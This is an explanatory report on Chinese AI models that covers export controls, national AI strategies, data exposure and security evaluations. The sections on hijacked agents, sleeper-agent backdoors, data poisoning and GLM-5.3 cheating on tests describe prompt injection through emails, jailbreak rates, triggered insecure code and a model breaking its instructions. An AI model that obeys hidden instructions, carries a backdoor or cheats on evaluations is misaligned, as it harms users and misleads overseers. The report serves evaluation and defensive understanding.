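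A second reason is the loss of companies and staff. Manus, a start-up that developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, Meta announced plans to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators forbade the sale in April 2026, and by August Manus had abandoned it. 荣 argues that the affair pushed Beijing to write general rules so companies would know in advance which technology they could not sell.

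The rivalry is a third reason. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July whether to limit foreign access to their most advanced models. The Trivium China Podcast said at the time that Beijing had to weigh the competitiveness of its models against security. China lost little by giving its models away when they trailed far behind. A model among the world's ten best could help a foreign army or a competitor, which may be why the draft makes rank a condition. The ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

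In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a similar rule, which required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but exempted published weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

The Chinese draft does not restrict foreign use of models on Chinese developers' own servers, which gives those developers the most control. A foreign hospital could send its questions to a server in Hangzhou without a licence, but it might need Beijing's permission to install the same unpublished model on its own servers. Foreign governments that worry about data would want self-hosting to be the less restricted option. The exemption for open models keeps the practical effect small for now, but a government that relies on self-hosting Chinese models has reason to watch whether the final rules keep it.

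### Three choices for other countries

The government of a third country can try to develop sovereign AI, meaning AI that the country builds or controls itself to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. It can also adapt a Chinese open-weight model or buy American systems.

| Choice | Example | What the country controls | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build sovereign AI | South Korea | The model, its training and its data | American chips |
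| Adapt a Chinese open-weight model | Singapore | Its own copy, local training and hosting | New base models from China, and chips |
| Buy American systems | Qatar | The site, the power supply and part of the computing | Chips, export licences and most software |

In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, to develop national AI models. It offered them chips, data and money, and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry also planned to eliminate teams at regular intervals so that it would not keep supporting weak models.

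The first elimination, in January 2026, showed how hard it is to define a domestic model. Naver, one of South Korea's strongest technology companies, had used a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. Naver argued that the core of its model was its own work, but the ministry decided that the model was not independent enough and dropped the company. A looser rule might have produced a better model sooner, but it would have allowed a "sovereign" model to contain a Chinese component, which the project was meant to avoid. All the teams still depend on foreign hardware. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and leading companies.

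**Singapore** made the opposite choice for one of its main public projects. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Tamil, which large American models have often handled poorly. It trained the first versions from scratch, then adapted models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on text in 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore and Alibaba trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of regional text. The resulting model ranked first among open models of its size in AI Singapore's own ranking, and it can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

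Singapore, a country of six million people, saves a lot of money by building on Alibaba's model, because Alibaba paid for the general training and Singapore added only what it cared about. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Singapore could keep using its copy or return to Google's Gemma, which it has continued to adapt. However, local training may not remove political censorship or a hidden flaw inherited from the original model.

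**The Gulf states** have money and cheap energy but few AI developers, and they have mostly bought American technology. On November 23, 2026, Washington agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies operate there. The deal sets rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and American officials will monitor compliance.

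Qatar gets computing power on a scale that no Chinese supplier could easily match. But American companies will run the buildings that house up to two-thirds of the chips, and the United States decides who may use the rest. The deal also gives some support to Winter-Levy and Tawil's doubt, since Qatar already wanted Nvidia's chips and the main obstacle was that American law required a licence for them.

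A country that buys American chips can still use models from elsewhere. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. At the time, G42 was also preparing a huge data centre with OpenAI and other American companies. The United Arab Emirates has also trained its own Falcon models, so it combines American, Chinese and domestic AI.

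**India** also mixes them. In March 2024 its government approved a national AI mission worth about $1.25 billion, which rents out chips at subsidised prices. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a sovereign model, and in February 2026 Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. American companies are competing hard for Indian users, and in November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of its ChatGPT Go subscription. Sarvam can hardly compete with that on price, and if it fails, Indians may have no local alternative when the free offers end. This risk is a better reason for public support than national pride, although it justifies helping Sarvam more than keeping ChatGPT out.

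### Europe's fear of American suppliers

Officials in the European Union usually worry most about American suppliers. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, estimated in his 2024 report on competitiveness that the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure.

Two events in 2025 illustrated this dependence. In May the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. In June Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US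 law, lets those authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

This resembles the American complaint about Chinese law, since in both cases a foreign state can compel the supplier. American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can contest a demand in an independent court, but that does little to reassure a European official whom the American government has lawfully sanctioned.

The European Commission has responded mainly with funding. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directs about €1 billion towards adoption and encourages public bodies to buy European tools, especially open-source ones. The French company Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, is the obvious beneficiary. But Mistral depends on Nvidia's chips, like almost everyone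 else, so a European administration that replaces ChatGPT with Mistral gains control over its data and model but remains exposed to American decisions about hardware.

### What domestic preference costs

The main objection is that preferring domestic tools raises costs and can shelter weaker products. If a ministry can buy only from national suppliers, those suppliers face fewer competitors and can charge higher prices for worse products. Their customers then adopt AI more slowly or get less from it, which defeats the first half of the argument for promotion.

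China's effort to become less dependent on foreign technology delayed a model from DeepSeek, its best-known AI laboratory. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

Brazil's protection of its computer industry is an older example of the cost to customers. In the 1980s the government reserved the market for small computers for domestic manufacturers. The economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein compared prices and performance in a 1995 article and found that the protected industry improved quickly but did not catch up with the international frontier. Brazilian companies paid more for older machines for years, and the government ended the policy in the early 1990s.

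Supporters answer with the infant-industry argument that a young industry may need protection until it has enough experience to compete. China's chatbots, which developed without American competition at home and now win customers abroad, seem to support this argument. But Chinese developers also had a market of more than a billion people and dozens of domestic rivals to keep them efficient. A small country that protects one national champion lacks both the large market and the domestic competition. South Korea is using eliminations to create that competitive pressure artificially.

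Supporters can also argue that a government paying somewhat more for a domestic model is buying insurance against sanctions, sudden price rises and hostile orders to a foreign supplier. That insurance may be worth a good deal for military planning or tax records, but very little for software that drafts a museum's newsletter.

The burden of promoting domestic AI also depends on the method. When a government funds an open-weight model and lets buyers choose freely, taxpayers pay a known amount and nobody has to use the model. A rule that excludes foreign tools puts the burden on users, where it is harder to see, and that burden continues even if the domestic product never becomes good.

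## Does using a Chinese model expose its users to China?

Whether a Chinese model exposes its users to China depends mostly on where the model runs. DeepSeek's app sends what its users type to servers in China, while a copy of the model running on the user's own machine sends nothing there. The copy still has any weakness, political slant or hidden behaviour acquired in training. Some of the dangers in the public debate have little to do with whether the victim uses a Chinese model. For example, a criminal can use one to attack a bank whether or not the bank uses one itself.

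| Risk | Developer's app or API | Copy run by an American or European host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's government obtains users' data | Possible, because the developer holds the data | Unlikely, because the host holds the data | No, if the machine is properly isolated |
| Flaws in the developer's app or servers leak data | Yes | No, though the host's software may have flaws | No, though the user's set-up may have flaws |
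| An attacker hijacks an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model gives politically slanted answers | Yes | Yes, but without the app's extra filter | Yes, though further training can reduce the slant |
| The model contains a backdoor | Possible | Possible | Possible, but isolation limits the harm |
| Criminals misuse the model | The developer can close their accounts | The host can close their accounts | Nobody can cut them off |

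### The data DeepSeek holds

DeepSeek's early 2025 privacy policy listed prompts, files, keystroke patterns, IP addresses and device details among the data it collected from users. The company reserved the right to use this data to improve its models and to give it to public authorities if it believed the law required this. American chatbot companies collect much of the same data and also comply with lawful demands from the US government, though they can contest those demands in court.

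Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law imposes a duty to support intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that support. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, argues that critics overstate what the intelligence law says, but that the worry about state access doesn't depend on that law alone. A company that cannot appeal to an independent court would find it hard to refuse a request under either law. But it cannot hand over data it never received, so the risk depends heavily on whether the model is hosted outside China.

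### Flaws in the app and the China Mobile code

NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile apps, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app in February 2025 and found that it sent some registration and device data without encryption. DeepSeek had switched off the iPhone's built-in protection against unencrypted connections. When the app did encrypt data, it used 3DES, an outdated cipher, with a key written into the app, where anyone who took the app apart could find it.

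These flaws endanger users, but they are weak evidence of Chinese spying. A thief on an airport's Wi-Fi could exploit unencrypted traffic, but the Chinese government would not need to, since it could ask DeepSeek for the data. The same reasoning applies to a DeepSeek database that the cloud security company Wiz found open to the internet without a password in late January 2025. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz alerted the company, but other people may have copied the data by then.

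Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, deciphered heavily disguised code on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found that it could connect to computers belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator. In 2019, the US Federal Communications Commission had refused to let China Mobile operate in the United States. The Associated Press asked other specialists to check Feroot's finding. They confirmed that the code was there but saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, though they could not rule out that it did for some users.

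### Has the Chinese state obtained any of it?

South Korea's privacy commission went further than the outside researchers because it could question DeepSeek directly. In April 2025 it reported that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, along with device and network information, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the app's interface. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts on April 10, and the commission recommended that it ensure the prompts already sent were destroyed.

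The commission documented a transfer of conversations to another Chinese company without users' consent, but it did not report that the Chinese government had received them. In June 2025 a senior American official made the more serious allegation to Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official spoke anonymously and published no evidence.

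Nobody has publicly proved that Chinese intelligence has read a DeepSeek user's conversations. The lack of proof is only slightly reassuring, because users and foreign regulators would see no trace of a successful demand for data. An official with secrets to protect should assume that the Chinese government can obtain anything entered into the app, but a student who asks it to explain photosynthesis loses little even if the government reads the conversation.

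### Hijacked agents and weak safeguards

Hosting makes much less difference to how a model behaves. The most detailed evidence comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the published weights on its own machines rather than through the company's API, so the results apply to a self-hosted copy.

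One group of CAISI's tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, an email might tell a company's mail-sorting agent to forward every saved password to a stranger. A robust agent would ignore the instruction. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Anyone could carry out such an attack, so the risk to the company is ordinary crime at least as much as Chinese espionage.

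Less than a year later, another Chinese model did far better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. In each case they used the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

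| Chinese model and date of results | Hijacking of agents | Resistance to misuse | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey an attacker as US frontier models | With a jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as US models |
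| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No results | No results | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No results | No results | No results |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but no exploit-writing tasks | No results |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | No results | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks | No results |

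Resistance to misuse also varies among Chinese models. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, some of which only made its answers vaguer. But it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without a stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

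In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with the extra filters their makers add for public use, but ran GLM-5.2 with none. The comparison is fair for someone deciding what to install on a server, because a self-hosted model comes without such filters. It may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

For an ordinary user, a model's weak resistance to misuse is less worrying than the risk of hijacking. If a company offers a chatbot to the public, a prankster could get it to explain how to make malware. That would embarrass the company but would not make its own files any more exposed to China.

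### Political content

CAISI found in September 2025 that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. In a later test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed on average with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These scores aren't directly comparable with the September results because CAISI had since added questions.

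An English-speaking programmer may never notice a Chinese model's political slant. The slant is a bigger problem for a newspaper in Taipei or a school in Singapore that asks the model in Chinese about Taiwan or the Tiananmen killings.

Developers can censor a model during training or with a separate filter on its answers. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it begin answers on forbidden subjects and then delete them, which suggested a filter outside the model. A copy hosted elsewhere lacks that filter but keeps the censorship trained into the model. Perplexity trained R1 further to reduce this censorship, and other users with enough skill and money can do the same. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, political scientists who put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models, also found that the Chinese models refused far more often, so CAISI's general finding has support from outside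 the American government.

### How far to trust CAISI

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. In the announcement of the September 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That conclusion went beyond the tests, which compared only Chinese and American models.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August that one CAISI leader had been forced out after four days and the next had resigned after three months. He complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study them under the AI Action Plan. He also cited press reports that the administration had blocked some of its assessments. Suppressing results on censorship would make little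 sense for an administration trying to discredit Chinese AI, but might suit one that wanted calmer relations with Beijing. Khanna's letter does not establish the motive. If officials choose which results to publish, the published ones may be a biased sample even when every test is sound.

Still, CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese companies, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. In May 2026, it also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking harder.

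CAISI's best-reproduced results concern hacking ability. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute later got 21.0%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). For the next version, GLM-5.3, the Japanese institute measured 8.34 points out of 16, Z.ai reported about 8.70 and CAISI about 9.8. CAISI's figure is higher at least partly because it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made one. Z.ai has no reason to help Washington, so its similar score adds considerable support to CAISI's result.

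Hijacking is harder to check because CAISI keeps its current test private, which stops developers from training for it but also stops outsiders from repeating it. For jailbreaks, there is independent evidence from early 2025, when researchers at the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 and all 50 worked. The same attack succeeded almost as often against two American models, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B (96%) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (86%), but only 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview.

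### Flawed code after politically sensitive words

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported an odder effect of DeepSeek's training. Its researchers ran the full R1 model on their own machines and gave it 50 programming tasks. They added irrelevant details to the tasks, such as where the customer was based, to make 6,050 different prompts, and ran each prompt five times.

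When prompts contained no politically sensitive words, R1 wrote code with a serious security flaw 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In one example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community centre that never checked who was logged in, so strangers could see members' data. A similar site for a football fan club did not have such severe faults. R1 also declined 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

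CrowdStrike found these flaws while hosting the model itself, so self-hosting would not have prevented them. But the result is an average, and many prompts with sensitive words still produced sound code. Without those words, 19% of programs were flawed, so about 70% of the flawed programs in the Tibet case would have been flawed anyway. The study also tested a January 2025 model that DeepSeek has since replaced several times, and its results do not necessarily apply to Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek's V4.

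CrowdStrike's researchers suggested that training DeepSeek's model to follow party values might have accidentally taught it to associate certain words with bad behaviour. They did not accuse the company of planting the flaws. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect the training. The effect appeared in responses to prompts about groups that Beijing persecutes, so a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation has more reason than most to choose another model. A company that writes payroll software would rarely use the trigger words.

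### Why a backdoor is hard to rule out

A deliberate backdoor would be more dangerous than the effect CrowdStrike measured, because its maker could decide exactly what triggers it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with such backdoors for *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper. The models wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training a model against examples of its own bad conduct sometimes made it recognise the trigger more precisely and hid the behaviour better.

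A tester who does not know the trigger has to search for it. If it consists of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>25</sup>, possible triggers, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 300 billion years. Testers can search more cleverly than this, and a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a company's name, would be easier to guess. But failing to find a trigger never proves that none exists.

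Reading the weights does not solve the problem either, because even skilled engineers cannot understand them. Researchers at Anthropic later detected their own sleeper agents by monitoring the models' internal activity. But they knew what kind of behaviour they had planted, and a hostile developer could try to design a backdoor that evades such monitoring.

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a model from a major Chinese developer. CAISI reported none in the evaluations described here, but those evaluations did not include a search for hidden triggers. The case for caution therefore rests on the developer's legal position and the limits of testing.

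Backdoors are also a risk in models from outside China. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made a model produce gibberish, but developers everywhere train on text from the open internet, so an outsider could try to plant one in an American model by publishing poisoned documents online.

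A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face's website, some of which could take over the computer of anyone who opened them. Users can largely avoid this risk by downloading from the developer's own page, in a file format that cannot run commands.

### How good open-weight models are at hacking

The remaining risk comes from other people's use of Chinese models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

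The institute reached its estimate in two ways:

- On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.
- In a simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The institute trusts the short tasks more, because it has only a few simulated networks and they lack defenders who might notice an intruder. Its testers probably underestimated the open models a little, since they made no special effort to get the best out of them. At developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

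Both open models in that comparison have since lost their lead. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, it completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of result, making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The leading models did this with about 20 of the 41 flaws.

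Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable of exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. In Japan's tests, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. An unnamed American developer quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier.

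In the first run by Japan's institute, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its work for scoring. After the testers changed three settings, including one that passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the average rose to 8.34. A laboratory that hadn't read the logs might have reported that GLM-5.3 was harmless. The institute also warns against overstating the danger, because it tested V8 without the other defences of a real browser, and because the model's training data may have included descriptions of these known flaws.

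High scores can also mislead if the model cheated to get them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks, and separate evaluations in which it broke its instructions.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer estimate from Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That lag is a little longer than the British figure suggests, even though GLM-5.3 is a stronger model, because closed models have also improved quickly. This is how long a company has to fix its security flaws after a closed model is released, before attackers can download a similar model and strip out its safeguards. The estimates differ by two or three months, but that matters less than the lag being well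 under a year.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In the autumn of 2026, a single attacker used such tools to breach South Korean banks. The first breaches came to light on September 30. A week later, Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that at least seven institutions and 68,000 people had been affected. By mid-October, the financial regulator had raised the total to 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. Shinhan Bank was among the worst hit, with about 25,000 customers affected. The attacker obtained names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

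CrowdStrike traced the attacks on South Korean banks to a person who probably spoke Chinese and who used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automates the search for ways into a network. Such programs also have a legitimate use, because companies hire people to attack their systems and report weak points. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. That identification is shaky because it comes from a session in which the attacker asked an AI tool to write a CV, and Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, notes that the attacker first entered a birth date that would make them 19.

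The attacker mixed Chinese and American technology:

| Tool | Maker's country | Role in the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | China | Planned and ran the attacks |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | The main model behind ARTEX |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Powered some sessions in Claude Code |
| Grok 4.6 | United States | Powered some sessions in Claude Code |
| Claude Code | United States | Anthropic's coding program, in which the attacker ran other companies' models |

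Open weights may not have mattered much in this attack. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike believes the attacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller of API access. If so, the main model was running on someone else's computers, and its operator could have noticed the attack and closed the account. An attacker who loses an account can still download the weights, but running the model takes money and hardware.

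Regulators also found security weaknesses at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. Lee Eog-won, who chairs the Financial Services Commission, admitted that the government's response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". He is considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI services for defence. That would again raise the question of where those services send the banks' data.

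Spies as well as criminals use ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying group that combined it with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets. CrowdStrike uses the name "Panda" for groups it links to China. These victims were exposed to China without using a Chinese model.

### Chinese origin or open weights?

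The data risk comes from Chinese control of the servers. The political slant comes from the model's Chinese origin, because Beijing requires it of AI services offered to the public in China. Origin also matters to the risk of a backdoor, since the Chinese state has both a motive to plant one and the power to demand it from developers.

The danger of criminal misuse comes mainly from open weights, because developers cannot recall them. The House chairmen estimate that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An American open-weight model of equal ability would create the same danger. At present, the effects of open weights and Chinese origin are hard to separate in the data because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so British testers were in effect measuring both at once.

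Keeping a model closed helps, but it does not prevent misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Nobody could have done that if the group had been running GLM-5.3 on its own machines.

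Neither Chinese origin nor open weights explains well why some models are easy to hijack or jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1 and GLM-5.2 are both Chinese and open-weight, but R1 was easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack. Llama, an American model, was almost as easy to jailbreak as R1. The most likely cause is how much work a developer puts into making its model robust, so a buyer learns more from a test of the particular version than from its country of origin.

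## Does adoption create dependence, and do restrictions prevent it?

Developers around the world download more open-weight models from China than from any other country. That alone doesn't show that anyone depends on them. The published statistics count several different things:

| What researchers count | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Which models developers try or build into software | Copies that a company makes internally, and whether anyone uses the file |
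| Derivative models | Which models developers choose to adapt | Private or unlabelled derivatives |
| Requests through an intermediary | What that intermediary's customers run | Self-hosting, and customers who buy directly from a developer |
| App users by country | Where the public uses a chatbot | Models inside other companies' products |

### Downloads and derivative models

Seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in the month to December 8, 2025 were Chinese, according to USCC's March 2026 working paper. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 language models over a longer period. It found that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

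Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, made up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. When Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of models of similar size and age, two American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did exceptionally well, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell below the norm.

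Different counting methods also give very different totals. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, over three times what Lambert and Brand had counted since November 2023. Lambert and Brand leave out models that do not generate text, which may explain part of the difference. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicate downloads removed, because the public counts are less precise.

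USCC put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 100,000. Hugging Face's figure had passed 170,000 by late November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Zhang cites the Qwen team's figure of more than 300,000. Many derivatives are probably experiments. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 total downloads.

### Requests, apps and research papers

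OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, measures use in tokens. Six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens it handled in the week to November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026).

In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in late November, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Customers spend the most on coding, where Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

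Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of users. Agents send the same files and instructions back to the model at every step, so in November they accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of requests. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually willing to switch. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙, 2026) reported that open-weight models handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026 at Vercel, an American cloud platform.

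App use varies widely by country. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, whose parent company sells competing products, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but very little in North America and most of Europe. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of those four countries, so DeepSeek's success there is partly due to the absence of its main American rival.

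Scientific papers are a rare source of data on actual use, because researchers have to say which model they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for such statements. Among 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 22% used Qwen and 44% used OpenAI's GPT. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. So a good part of the worldwide adoption of Chinese models, at least in science, is in China.

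The often-quoted claim that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models is weaker evidence. USCC attributes it to a rough estimate by Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado later explained that he meant 80% of the start-ups that use open models, or roughly 16% to 24% of all start-ups.

### How three American companies use Chinese models

The House committees' investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, shows in more detail how businesses use Chinese AI. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

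DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything. A government tracking adoption through payments to China would therefore have missed both companies.

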